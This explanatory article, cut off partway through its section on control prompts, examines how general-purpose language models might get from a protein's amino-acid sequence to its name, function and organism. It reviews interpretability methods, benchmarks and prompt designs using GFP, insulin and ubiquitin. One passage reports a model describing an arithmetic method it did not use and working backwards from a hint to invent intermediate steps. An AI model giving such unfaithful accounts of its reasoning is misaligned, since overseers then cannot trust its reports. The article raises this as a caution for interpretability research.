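# Tracing how language models go from an amino-acid sequence to a protein's name and properties

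## The question and the background it needs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Given this string, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can sometimes state correctly what the protein does or which organism makes it. It is not obvious how they do this. A model might first identify the protein and then recall a fact about it, as a biologist who recognised the sequence would. It might also get from the letters to the fact without identifying the protein. Both routes would produce the same answer but differ in the model's internal computation, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute their outputs) can partly read and partly alter.

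Green fluorescent protein, or GFP, is a convenient test case. It comes from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* and glows green under blue or ultraviolet light, and cell biologists have spent three decades attaching it to other proteins to see where those proteins go. Its chain has 238 amino acids:

MSKGEELFTG VVPILVELDG DVNGHKFSVS GEGEGDATYG KLTLKFICTT GKLPVPWPTL VTTFSYGVQC FSRYPDHMKQ HDFFKSAMPE GYVQERTIFF KDDGNYKTRA EVKFEGDTLV NRIELKGIDF KEDGNILGHK LEYNYNSHNV YIMADKQKNG IKVNFKIRHN IEDGSVQLAD HYQQNTPIGD GPVLLPDNHY LSTQSALSKD PNEKRDHMVL LEFVTAAGIT HGMDELYK

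The spaces only make the letters easier to count. The prompt contains one unbroken string, followed by the start of a sentence for the model to complete, either "The function of this protein is" or "This protein comes from the organism". Good completions would be "fluorescence" and "*Aequorea victoria*".

### Proteins and the models that process them

Biologists call each amino acid in a chain a residue. Each of the twenty common amino acids has its own letter, such as M for methionine, S for serine and K for lysine. The order of the residues largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein can do. In GFP, the serine, tyrosine and glycine at positions 65 to 67 react with one another after the chain folds, forming the part that glows. So the letters contain the information about function, at least in principle.

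Two proteins are homologous if they descend from the same ancestral protein. The descendants pick up different changes but usually keep much of the original, so homologous proteins tend to have similar sequences and often similar jobs. A protein family is a group of such relatives. The globins, for example, include haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and myoglobin, which stores it in muscle. GFP's relatives, found in other jellyfish and in corals, don't all glow green. According to *Protein Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Pfam, a standard database, defines a family by aligning its members' sequences residue by residue and adding a statistical profile of which residues tend to occur at each position. One can tell that a sequence fits the globin profile without knowing which globin it is.

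Protein language models, such as the widely used ESM-2, learn from sequences alone. They train on millions of proteins, learning to predict residues that have been hidden or that come next in the chain. Such a model cannot connect what it represents about GFP to the phrase "green fluorescent protein" or to a jellyfish, because neither occurs in its training data. A general-purpose language model learns from text of every kind, including papers, patents and database entries in which sequences appear next to names, organisms and functions. It can therefore link a run of residues to a name, and the name to what people have written about that protein.

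The two kinds have begun to overlap. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, predicts the next residue of little-studied proteins better than every open protein language model in the comparison. There are also hybrids, in which a protein language model converts the sequence into numbers and passes them to a text model. The text model never has to interpret the letters itself, so it may reach its answer quite differently.

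### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which the model receives instead of individual letters. In English, tokens are words or pieces of words, while in a protein sequence they are irregular fragments of one or more letters. One model's tokeniser might split MSKGEELFTG into "MS", "KG", "EEL" and "FTG", and another might split it differently. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.

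That vector is the start of the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, which *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, likens to a memory that the parts of the model read from and write to. These parts are arranged in a few dozen layers, with two in each layer. Attention brings information from earlier token positions to the current one. Without it, the stream at the last word of the GFP prompt could contain nothing about a residue two hundred letters back. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at one position at a time, and much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in the MLPs. Both parts add their output to the stream without overwriting anything. If the vector h enters a layer, then h + a + m leaves it, where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. Because the contributions are added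 together, it makes sense to ask how much each one affected the answer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as likely.

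A concept is usually spread over many numbers in the vector, and each number contributes to many concepts. In many experiments, a concept behaves like a direction in the space of possible vectors. Adding to the stream along that direction strengthens the concept, and subtracting weakens it. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it tends to stand for one recognisable thing. For the GFP prompt, the interesting features would be those for GFP itself, fluorescent proteins as a class, jellyfish and light.

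Within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only from shallower layers to deeper ones and from earlier positions to later ones. "Before" and "after" therefore have a definite meaning inside the model, and the dispute about routes is largely about what comes first.

### The possible routes

Suppose the model completes "The function of this protein is" with "fluorescence", without writing out any reasoning first. It could have reached that answer in three simple ways.

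- **The name route** goes from the letters to the identity of the protein to the property. Somewhere on the way the model forms an internal representation of which protein this is, and later layers use it to compute the answer. Call that representation the identity step. It need not be the word "GFP". It has to single out this protein, and the answer has to depend on it.
- **The family route** goes from the letters to a broader class, such as "fluorescent protein" or "globin", and from the class to the property. The model never represents the specific protein.
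- **The direct route** goes from the letters to the property with neither the protein nor its family on the way. The model might have learned that text containing MSKGEELFTG tends to have "fluorescence" somewhere near it, and nothing more than that.

The model may also use several routes in parallel, each raising the logit of the same answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes parallel paths in arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path computes the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit, and the two combine into 95. The name may also come only after the answer. The model would reach "fluorescence" by the family route or the direct route, and only then, in deeper layers or when someone asks for the name, would it compute that a fluorescent protein with this sequence is GFP. A GFP feature in that model would be a by-product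 that played no part in producing the answer "fluorescence".

The possibilities differ in what should be inside the model before it answers, and in what should happen if a researcher replaces its representation of GFP with that of another protein, such as human insulin.

| Possibility | Present before the answer | Effect of replacing GFP with human insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Name route | A representation of GFP | Both answers follow: the function becomes controlling blood sugar, the organism becomes human |
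| Family route | "Fluorescent protein", nothing specific to GFP | None, though replacing the class with "hormone" changes the function |
| Direct route | Neither | None, and replacing the class does nothing either |
| Parallel routes | More than one of the above | Partial: "fluorescence" loses probability but may stay on top |
| Name after the answer | GFP appears only once the answer has formed | The answer stands, and only the name given afterwards changes |

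The name route and the family route are the hardest pair to separate, at least with a question about function, because "fluorescent protein" fixes the function about as well as "GFP" does. A question about the organism separates them better. Many species make fluorescent proteins, so a model that has only the class should fall back on a typical member and answer "jellyfish" or "coral". Finding a family feature isn't evidence against the name route, since the model may well identify the family first and then the protein. The test is whether the specific identity affects the answer when the family stays the same. On the name route, swapping GFP for a fluorescent protein from another species should change the organism in the model's answer but not the function.

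If the replacement changes both answers in the right way, that is strong evidence for an identity step. If neither answer changes, that is weaker evidence against one, because the researcher may have picked the wrong direction in the vector.

### What an answer shows, and what evidence exists

All of these possibilities produce the same correct answer, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer "Austin" because it saw that question in training, without first identifying the state as Texas. The problem is worse for GFP, because its sequence appears in many papers and most frontier models can recite it, as Tu notes. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the strongest models predict protein structures by recall. Even if the same is true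 of function, calling the performance memorisation doesn't establish whether the model recalls the function through the protein's name or directly from its sequence.

A model's account of how it reached an answer may describe a method it did not use, so asking it is not enough. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes carrying the 1, but Anthropic found that it used a different method internally. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic some other way. On a harder problem, when given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce intermediate steps that would lead to it. A person would explain a protein's fluorescence by writing "This is GFP, which fluoresces", so a model that learned from people would write the same thing whichever route it had taken.

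Writing the name down can also change how the model reaches its answer. Once "GFP" is in the text, attention can bring it to every later position, and the model may then use it, even if it would have taken another route when answering immediately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports a similar effect in mathematics. When researchers suppressed the most active word-like representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its score on school mathematics problems held up much better if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. The GFP prompt is therefore informative when the model has to answer immediately.

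*J-Space* sets out three criteria for claiming to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify the concept, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. For GFP, this would mean locating a representation of the protein, showing that changing it changes the model's answer, and showing that the model uses it to answer both the question about function and the question about the organism.

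Nobody appears to have traced how a general-purpose language model goes from an amino-acid sequence to a protein's name and properties. As of December 2026, there is no known published attribution graph of a protein question in such a model. An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The available evidence comes from related work.

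The closest evidence comes from the J-lens, a method that lists the words an internal activation disposes the model to say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude processes the raw letters of a protein, the list contains the protein's biological function. So a general-purpose model can get from letters to biology without writing out any steps. But the model could reach the function by several routes, and finding it in the readout doesn't show which one the model took. Even a readout of "GFP" wouldn't prove that the model used the protein's name to get there. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts both when the model continued a Spanish passage and when it named a famous author in the passage's language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French"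 inside the model changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. A representation of GFP could likewise be present without affecting the model's answer.

Research on protein language models has got further in tracing circuits. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) presents ProtoMech, a method that extracts small circuits from ESM-2. These circuits use less than 1% of the features available to the method and keep up to 79% of the model's accuracy. MIT News reports on a study of a protein language model whose features most often encoded the protein's family and certain functions, as one would expect if the family route were common. However, these models have no protein names to recall, so the results are little evidence of how a model that has names works.

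The causal evidence is best for ordinary two-step questions. When Anthropic replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, the answer to the Dallas question changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unstated intermediate concept made the matching new answer the top one in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. So general-purpose models use an intermediate concept at least a good part of the time. But "Dallas" is a common word with many associations in the training text, while a model would have to piece together the identity of GFP from parts of a 238-letter string. Whether it does so before answering, or at all, remains to be tested.

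## Which models recognise proteins from their letters

If a model cannot identify a protein from its letters, it has no identification step to trace. An attribution graph of its answer would still contain features and arrows, but any explanation a reader drew from them would describe how the model guesses. Choosing a model and proteins it can identify therefore comes before building any graph.

Whether a model recognises a protein depends on what one means by recognition. A model may continue a protein's sequence correctly without being able to name the protein, or place a protein in the right family without being able to identify which member it is. Most published tests measure only one of these abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence of the others.

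### Memorised text and learned statistics

A model might recognise GFP because it memorised training text in which the GFP sequence appeared many times next to the words "green fluorescent protein". Alternatively, it might have learned from thousands of related sequences which residues tend to occur where, so that it can classify a sequence that was not in its training data. Protein language models learn sequence statistics of this kind.

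Testing a model on GFP can't show whether it learned from UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, or only from papers, because GFP's sequence is in both. A model trained only on the papers could continue MSKGEELFTG, the start of that sequence, just as well as one trained on the whole of UniProt. The same is true of insulin, haemoglobin and nearly every other protein people would think to try. A test that separates the two explanations needs proteins whose sequences are in the databases and almost nowhere else.

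Whether a model relies on memorised text or learned statistics matters for tracing. Recognition from memorised text may depend on a short stretch of letters, perhaps only the first ten, and is equally consistent with the name route and the direct route. Learned statistics can draw on residues all along the chain, and most naturally identify a protein's family. Ouyang describes frontier models as predicting protein structures by "recall", which could mean either.

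### Predicting the next residue

Tu built a test from 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and archaea. They belong to 167 Pfam families of unknown function. At most three papers discuss any one family, nobody has solved a structure in any of them, and UniProt contains no close relative of any of the proteins. Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model everything before the cut, asked for the next ten residues and scored only the first. Tu then asked the same questions about a shuffled copy of each protein, which has the same letters in random order, making 6,680 questions in total. The questions, the models' replies and a program for testing further models are public, according to *LLM-bioseq-probe*, Toolome's directory entry for the test.

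The shuffled copies measure how well a model does by guessing. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) found in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* that rules using no model, such as repeating the last residue, score 7 to 10% on these questions. Any accuracy well above that on real sequences must come from the order of the letters.

Of the 22 general-purpose models that Tu tested, only recent Claude models predicted the next residue clearly better on real proteins than on shuffled ones. This difference first appeared in Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.2 was correct 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% of the time on shuffled ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.9% and 7.5%. The table shows a selection of the models, with protein language models for comparison.

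| Model | Kind | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 8.9 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein language model | 7.0 |
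| GPT-6 Astra, the best from another vendor | General-purpose | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.8, the best open-weight model | General-purpose | 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 0.9 |

ESM-2 does badly here because it was trained to fill a gap using the residues on both sides, and this test gives it only those on the left. Given both sides, it reaches 34.6 points. Fable 5.2 beats ProGen3 and ProtGPT3, which are the fairer comparison because they read from left to right, as general-purpose models do.

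To check whether the chat format was causing the other vendors' models to score low, Tu had the models that allowed it continue a file in FASTA, the plain-text format in which databases distribute sequences. Their scores stayed near zero.

The pattern of successes suggests that the models have learned statistics of protein sequences. Tu added 90 smaller families, for 257 in total, and found that the latest Claude models do better on larger families, as protein language models do. Papers about these families can't explain this, because there are almost none, and the models succeed even on families with no papers. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen also collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. None had an earlier relative with half or more of its residues identical. The latest Claude models still predicted them. The models can't have memorised these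 sequences, so they must have learned regularities that carry over to new proteins.

Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of the test and found a weaker effect. They used one protein from each of 68 families, with two cuts per protein. Fable 5.2 scored 25.0% on real sequences and 7.4% on shuffled ones at a low effort setting, and 41.2% and 11.8% at a high setting. Tu reported 58.8% for the same real questions. Opus 5.5 did detectably better on real sequences than on shuffled ones only at high effort. Mungall and Joachimiak suspect that randomly sampled answers and extra text added by their software lowered the scores, but they did not test this.

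The two studies also disagree about whether written reasoning helps, which matters more for tracing. In Tu's data, answers were as accurate without written reasoning as with it, but in the repeat, raising the effort setting raised accuracy. At the low setting, Fable 5.2 was right on 57.9% of the real questions where it reasoned first and 12.2% of the others, although it chose when to reason and may have done so on easier questions. An attribution graph covers a single pass through the model, so if the ability depends on written reasoning, a graph of an immediate answer may show little of it.

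A model that can predict residues may not be able to name the protein. In UniProt's FASTA files, a line with the protein's name and organism comes before the sequence, so a model trained to predict the next token of such a file learns to go from the name to the letters. Recognising a protein from its letters requires the reverse, which has to be tested separately.

### Recognising a family and reading its residues

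Pseudoenzymes are proteins that have kept the overall shape of an enzyme family but lost its activity, often because they lack one or more of the residues that carry out the reaction. Published estimates put them at 5 to 15% of the proteins in enzyme families. They are a good test of whether a model takes account of individual residues as well as the family, because a model that recognises only the family will classify them as active.

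Mungall and Joachimiak made most of their test sequences themselves. They took 20 active kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and changed one residue in each. In one version they replaced the aspartate that the reaction needs with asparagine. In another they replaced the lysine that binds ATP, the molecule supplying the phosphate, with methionine. They also changed an active-site residue to alanine in 20 enzymes of other kinds. Then they asked four models which catalytic residues were present, which were missing, and whether the protein was active.

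Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 original kinases active and none of the 20 aspartate mutants. Fable 5.2 identified the changed position in 57 of the 60 mutants, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon each identified it in 47. The older Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 21, nearly all of them aspartate mutants. So at least the newest models don't base their answers on the protein's family alone.

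A model could get these results by calling any altered sequence inactive, so the study added decoys, in which the same kind of substitution occurs elsewhere in the same protein, at a position with no known function. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each called all 58 decoys active, but called only 3 and 8, respectively, of the 58 corresponding catalytic mutants active. Opus 4.6, at low effort, hardly distinguished the two groups, calling 50 decoys and 45 mutants active. Neon was not tested on decoys. Nobody measured the mutants' activity in a laboratory, so the results show that the answers depend on the catalytic position, but not that every answer is correct.

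A model could reach a result like this in more than one way. It might combine knowledge of the protein family with a reading of the letters, by recognising a kinase, recalling that kinases need an aspartate at a certain point, and finding asparagine there. But Mungall and Joachimiak point out that a model could also first identify the original protein and then recall which residues that particular protein needs. The mutants differ from well-known proteins by one letter, which would do little to hide the original protein.

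Results for natural proteins in the same study hint that the models sometimes recall a protein's database entry and sometimes judge from its sequence. Twenty of the proteins have names containing "inactive" in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators have reviewed. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon called 18, 18 and 19 of these inactive. In nearly all of those answers, the model's name for the protein already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so the models were probably recalling the database entry. But all three models called the worm protein kin-32 active, citing its sequence, which has all the usual kinase motifs. Swiss-Prot names it an inactive kinase because it showed no activity in an experiment, so even if the models knew the name, it did not decide their answer.

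The models could reason before answering in all of these tests. Fable 5.2 and Neon typically wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and Opus 5.5 wrote about half that. The study therefore shows what the models can do with written reasoning, but not that they can identify a protein or inspect its residues in a single forward pass.

### Naming the protein or its function

The same four models also had to name the Pfam families in 45 bacterial and archaeal proteins. Fable 5.2 got at least one family right for 39 of them, Opus 5.5 for 35, Neon for 20 and Opus 4.6 for 7. Fable 5.2 also gave the exact family for 8 of 15 proteins from obscure families of unknown function. These families usually have names like DUF3119, whose number cannot be worked out from biology, so the model must have learned which sequences carry which label, presumably from database records. This is better evidence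 than any next-residue score that a model can get from letters to names, though the names are of families rather than individual proteins.

Specific proteins are harder to recognise. For 12 proteins whose structures came out in August 2026 or later and had no close match among earlier structures, Fable 5.2 named the function correctly for 5, Opus 5.5 for 4 and Neon for 2. Most of the proteins they got right belong to large, well-studied families. Neon correctly placed a human protein called ASPRV1 among the aspartic proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins, but misidentified it as another member, DDI2, and described what DDI2 does. The description matched the wrong name, as one would expect if Neon used the name route. But Neon wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it may have picked up "DDI2" from its own text.

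Asking a model whether it recognises a protein can't replace testing whether it does. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 4 of the 12 proteins, more than any other model, but had the worst structure predictions. Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise none but named 4 functions correctly.

Larger benchmarks cover more models, most of them older. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains multiple-choice questions about proteins first made public after 1 January 2025. Its twelve tasks include choosing the reaction a protein catalyses, its location in the cell and its active site. Given only the sequence, GPT-5 averaged 60.5%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 40.2%, and dropped to 35.1% without a reasoning step.

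Multiple-choice tests overstate a model's ability, because the correct answer is among the options. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching*, gave models the raw sequences of 1,057 proteins that entered Swiss-Prot in 2025 and had them fill in the fields of the entry themselves. GPT-5 got the protein family right for 24.1% and the enzyme information for 18.4%. In a separate experiment, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.54% on enzyme information and 0.82% on biological pathways from the sequence alone. It scored 61.45% on location in the cell, but there are only a few common locations, so a model can get many right by naming likely ones. When Liu and colleagues added the output of InterProScan, a program that matches sequences to known family patterns, the score for protein family rose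 to 92.98%. So the sequence contains enough information to identify the family, but the model fails to extract it without help.

Newer closed models may do better, though no one has run them all on the same questions. *Trion-1* (2026), a paper on a language model for protein sequences, structures and text, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.33% on 150 questions about function and family.

Models score much lower on recently published proteins than on older ones. Rong and colleagues compared proteins published in 2020 with proteins published in 2025 on five LiveProteinBench tasks. GPT-5's score fell from 66.8% to 38.5%, and that of the open-weight DeepSeek-v3 from 50.1% to 35.3%. GPT-5's steepest fall, from 65.5% to 24.0%, was on EC numbers, the codes that classify enzymes by the reaction they catalyse. Rong and colleagues take this as a sign that models have memorised older entries. Memorisation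 probably explains most of the drop, although proteins that nobody had characterised before 2025 may also be inherently harder.

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one LiveProteinBench example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right reaction after writing that the "ATP" and "ADP" in the sequence suggested an enzyme that uses ATP. In a protein sequence, those letters stand for alanine, threonine, aspartate and proline, and have nothing to do with the molecules ATP and ADP. The written reasoning may not reflect what the model computed. If it does, the model took a direct route based on a coincidence of spelling, and its answer was still scored as correct.

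Some benchmarks don't test recognition. PG-LLM, which Mungall and Joachimiak describe, gives thirteen general-purpose models a protein, a description of a laboratory measurement and a list of altered sequences to rank. A model could rank these sequences without knowing what the protein is. Across 276 such tasks, the best model beat most specialised predictors that work from sequence alone, but not the leading specialised predictor.

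### What outsiders can trace

The models with the best evidence of recognition are closed. Building an attribution graph requires access to a model's internal activations, which for Claude only Anthropic and people it authorises have. Other researchers can build graphs only for open-weight models, and all seven of those in Tu's test scored within two points of zero.

These models can rely only on memorised text, which limits them to famous proteins. Even for those, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that can recite the GFP sequence may still be unable to name the protein when given that sequence. None of these tests measures whether an open-weight model can name a well-known protein immediately from its letters. Some can probably do so for GFP and human insulin. The first thing to measure is how well known a protein must be for them to name it.

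Including similar proteins and their functions in the prompt would spoil the experiment, because a model can copy the function from one of them without recognising the protein being tested. In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed several general-purpose models similar proteins with questions and answers about them, then asked about a new one. The models' scores for word overlap with the reference answers rose by 7% on average.

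Fine-tuning is more promising. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) trained Ministral 3 3B, a small open-weight model, to write a protein's organism and function from its sequence. Training took about seven hours on one GPU. They tested the model on 1,444 held-out proteins, using another language model as the grader. The fine-tuned model named the right organism for 40.4% of them and gave a usable description of the function for 19.9%. Most answers scored either very low or very high, so the model tended to either reproduce the correct entry or write a fluent entry for some other protein.

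The combined results for function and organism count against an identity step. The model got both right for only 8.7% of proteins, and even when its description of the function was perfect, it named the right organism only half the time. In one case, it described a pig protein's function word for word but assigned the protein to humans. If it had identified the pig protein, it should have got both right. It seems to have taken the family route, recognising the protein's family, whose members have nearly identical descriptions, and filling in a common species. This is also a reason for caution about the scores, because Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko split their data at random, so close relatives of the test proteins may have been in the training set.

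A graph of a fine-tuned model would also show only how a model can solve the task after training on exactly that task. A model that learned to recognise proteins from general text might work differently.

### A pass mark before tracing

Researchers have no agreed standard for when a model recognises a protein well enough to be worth tracing. A reasonable standard would test the name and the properties separately, with the model answering immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The following thresholds are a proposal.

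- **For each protein,** the model gives the right name, the right function and the right organism in at least nine of ten wordings of each question. Each right answer is also at least ten times as likely after the real sequence as after a shuffled copy.
- **For the model as a whole,** at least twenty proteins pass, including at least five pairs from the same family but different organisms.

The name has to be on the list because a model could reach a correct function by any route. The properties have to be there too, because a model might give the name without being able to connect it to anything. The organism is the hardest item, since a model usually can't infer it from the protein's family. The tenfold rule will rightly exclude many human proteins, because a model that answers "human" whatever the sequence has not recognised the protein. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko found that "human" was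 the most common wrong answer for the organism.

The pairs allow later swaps between members of the same family. Twenty proteins is a compromise between effort and precision. If a swap worked on 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 48% to 85%, which is wide but rules out a swap that rarely works. Five proteins would be too few to give a useful percentage.

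If a model gets the function of some fluorescent protein right in every wording but never gets its name, that protein can still be a good comparison for GFP, because the model probably answers by the family route or the direct route. This isn't certain, since a model may represent something that it can't put into words. But if the graphs for the two proteins turn out alike, features labelled "GFP" probably contributed little to the answer about GFP.

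Tu's public test is also worth running on the chosen model. If the model scores near zero but still names GFP correctly, it is almost certainly relying on memorised text, and will probably fail on an obscure relative of GFP that folds and glows in the same way. If only a handful of proteins pass, a researcher can still trace them, but the result will be a case study of those proteins. A protein as famous as GFP is a poor guide to the rest.

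## Writing prompts that separate the routes

All three routes lead from GFP's letters to "fluorescence", so telling them apart requires proteins and questions for which the routes would give different answers. It also requires control prompts, which show whether the model used the sequence at all.

### What a protein's name fixes

The name "GFP" determines both the function and the organism. UniProt, where GFP has the accession number P42212, describes the function in less familiar terms. RCSB PDB's *Green fluorescent protein* page quotes its description of GFP as an "energy-transfer acceptor" that turns the blue light of another jellyfish protein, aequorin, into green. A model that learned from database records may start its answer with "energy", and a researcher should count that as correct. SWISS-MODEL's *P42212 (GFP_AEQVI)* page lists an identical sequence under the bacterium *Azotobacter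 vinelandii*, presumably because someone had put the jellyfish gene into it.

Asking which organism GFP comes from does not separate the name route from the family route well. GFP is the fluorescent protein people write about most, so a model that recognises only the family could also answer "*Aequorea victoria*". It is better to ask about a relative such as DsRed, a red fluorescent protein from the mushroom coral *Discosoma*, because the name route then leads to a coral and the family route probably leads to a jellyfish.

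Some relatives differ in function too. *A colourless green fluorescent protein homologue from the non-fluorescent hydromedusa Aequorea coerulescens* (2003) describes a relative of GFP that showed neither fluorescence nor colour when made in bacteria, although random mutation produced versions that glowed green. The family route would give "fluorescence" for this protein, and the name route would not. But few models are likely to identify it correctly, and a model that misidentified it as GFP would also output "fluorescence", through the name route. The researcher therefore also has to ask for the name in a separate run.

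The name "insulin" specifies a protein's function, lowering blood sugar, but not its organism. The cell first makes a precursor of about 110 residues, then cuts out the hormone, which has 51 residues in two chains, A and B. The hormone varies at only three positions among the six animals below. The amino-acid letters for humans, pigs and rabbits come from *A Fresh Look at Islet Isolation from Rabbit Pancreases* (Vasilchikova, Ermakova and colleagues, 2024); those for dogs and cattle from *Insulins for the long term management of diabetes mellitus in dogs* (Shiel and Mooney, 2022); and those for the green monkey from UniProt's *P30407 · INS_CHLAE*.

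| Animal | A chain, position 8 | A chain, position 10 | B chain, position 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | T | I | T |
| Green monkey | T | I | T |
| Pig | T | I | A |
| Dog | T | I | A |
| Rabbit | T | I | S |
| Cattle | A | V | A |

The sequence of the insulin hormone doesn't always identify the species, because humans and green monkeys have the same one, as do pigs and dogs. If a model answers "human" for the human, pig and cattle hormones, it may have recognised insulin and guessed the species. If it answers "cattle" for the cattle hormone, it has used something more specific than the name "insulin".

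For this test, the prompt should contain the two finished chains, with labels, rather than the precursor. The precursor also includes the C-peptide, a stretch that the cell removes. The human and pig C-peptides differ by nine substitutions and two missing residues, which gives the model many more clues to the species.

Ubiquitin is the extreme case. It has 76 residues, and cells attach it to other proteins, often to mark them for breakdown. All eukaryotic cells contain it, including those of animals, plants and fungi, according to PROSITE's *Ubiquitin domain signature and profile*. Its sequence is the same in cattle, insects and humans, and the yeast and oat versions differ from theirs at only three residues, according to Proteopedia's *Ubiquitin Structure & Function*. A model given just the sequence can only guess which animal it came from, even if it answers confidently.

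The prompt should contain only the first 76 residues of the database sequence, because a model could tell the full human and mouse sequences apart, which would spoil the example. The human entry, UniProt's *P0CG47 · UBB_HUMAN*, gives a precursor of 229 residues, made up of three copies of ubiquitin and a final C. The mouse entry, UniProt's *P0CG49 · UBB_MOUSE*, has four copies and a final Y.

### Guesses and shortcuts

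Researchers studying two-step factual questions have faced the same problem. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The source entity is "Imagine", the bridge entity is John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, and the target entity is Yoko Ono. In the GFP prompt, the amino-acid letters are the source, GFP is the bridge and the jellyfish is the target. A shortcut is any route to the target that skips the bridge.

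*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. In the first, the answer often appears with the question, whatever the subject. For example, so much text about proteins concerns human ones that a model asked which organism a protein comes from can answer "human" without using the sequence. In the second, the answer often appears near the subject, or near a fragment of it, whatever the question. A link between MSKGEELFTG and "fluorescence" would be a shortcut of this kind, and also the simplest form of the direct route.

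By the paper's criterion, a shortcut is possible whenever a model can answer correctly from part of the query. A researcher can therefore check for shortcuts in protein prompts by deleting the sequence and keeping the question, or by keeping the sequence and changing the question. If "jellyfish" is nearly as likely after "The function of this protein is" as after a question about the animal, the sequence is making associated words more likely regardless of the question.

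With ordinary facts, one can look for subjects and answers that seldom appear together in text. With proteins this is close to impossible, because a UniProt entry puts the name, function, organism and sequence on the same page. A researcher can't select proteins that are free of shortcuts and has to measure what the shortcuts contribute. A simple measure is how much the sequence raises the log-probability of the answer:

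gain = ln p(answer | sequence) − ln p(answer | no sequence)

Suppose a model with no sequence gives "human" a probability of 0.4 and "jellyfish" 0.001. If GFP's sequence raises "jellyfish" to 0.3, its log probability rises by ln 300, or 5.7. If human insulin's sequence raises "human" to 0.6, the gain is only 0.4, even though "human" is now twice as likely as "jellyfish" was with GFP. An answer that starts at 0.4 can gain at most about 0.9, so "human" is a poor choice of test answer.

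Testing the two steps separately also helps. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) does this inside the model, using neurons associated with particular facts. When a model answers a two-step question correctly, the method compares these neurons' activity with their activity when the prompt asks for each fact alone. If the neurons for either fact are much less active during the two-step question, the answer counts as a shortcut. A cruder version for proteins uses only the model's answers. The researcher asks for the name given the letters, then for the organism given the name. A model that gets from the letters to the organism but fails at either of these steps probably didn't take the name route.

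Internal measurements also need a comparison, since any protein-like string might somewhat raise a model's internal signal for "GFP". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) built 45,595 pairs of one-step and two-step prompts from well-known entities and measured how often a model's internal recall of the bridge entity rises when the prompt is changed to refer to that entity indirectly. The corresponding measurement for GFP is how much the signal rises when the real sequence replaces a control.

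### The control prompts

The first control replaces the amino-acid letters with the words "green fluorescent protein", so it tests only the step from name to property. If the model fails here, it can't give the property even when told the name, so its failure on the sequence doesn't show whether it recognized the protein.

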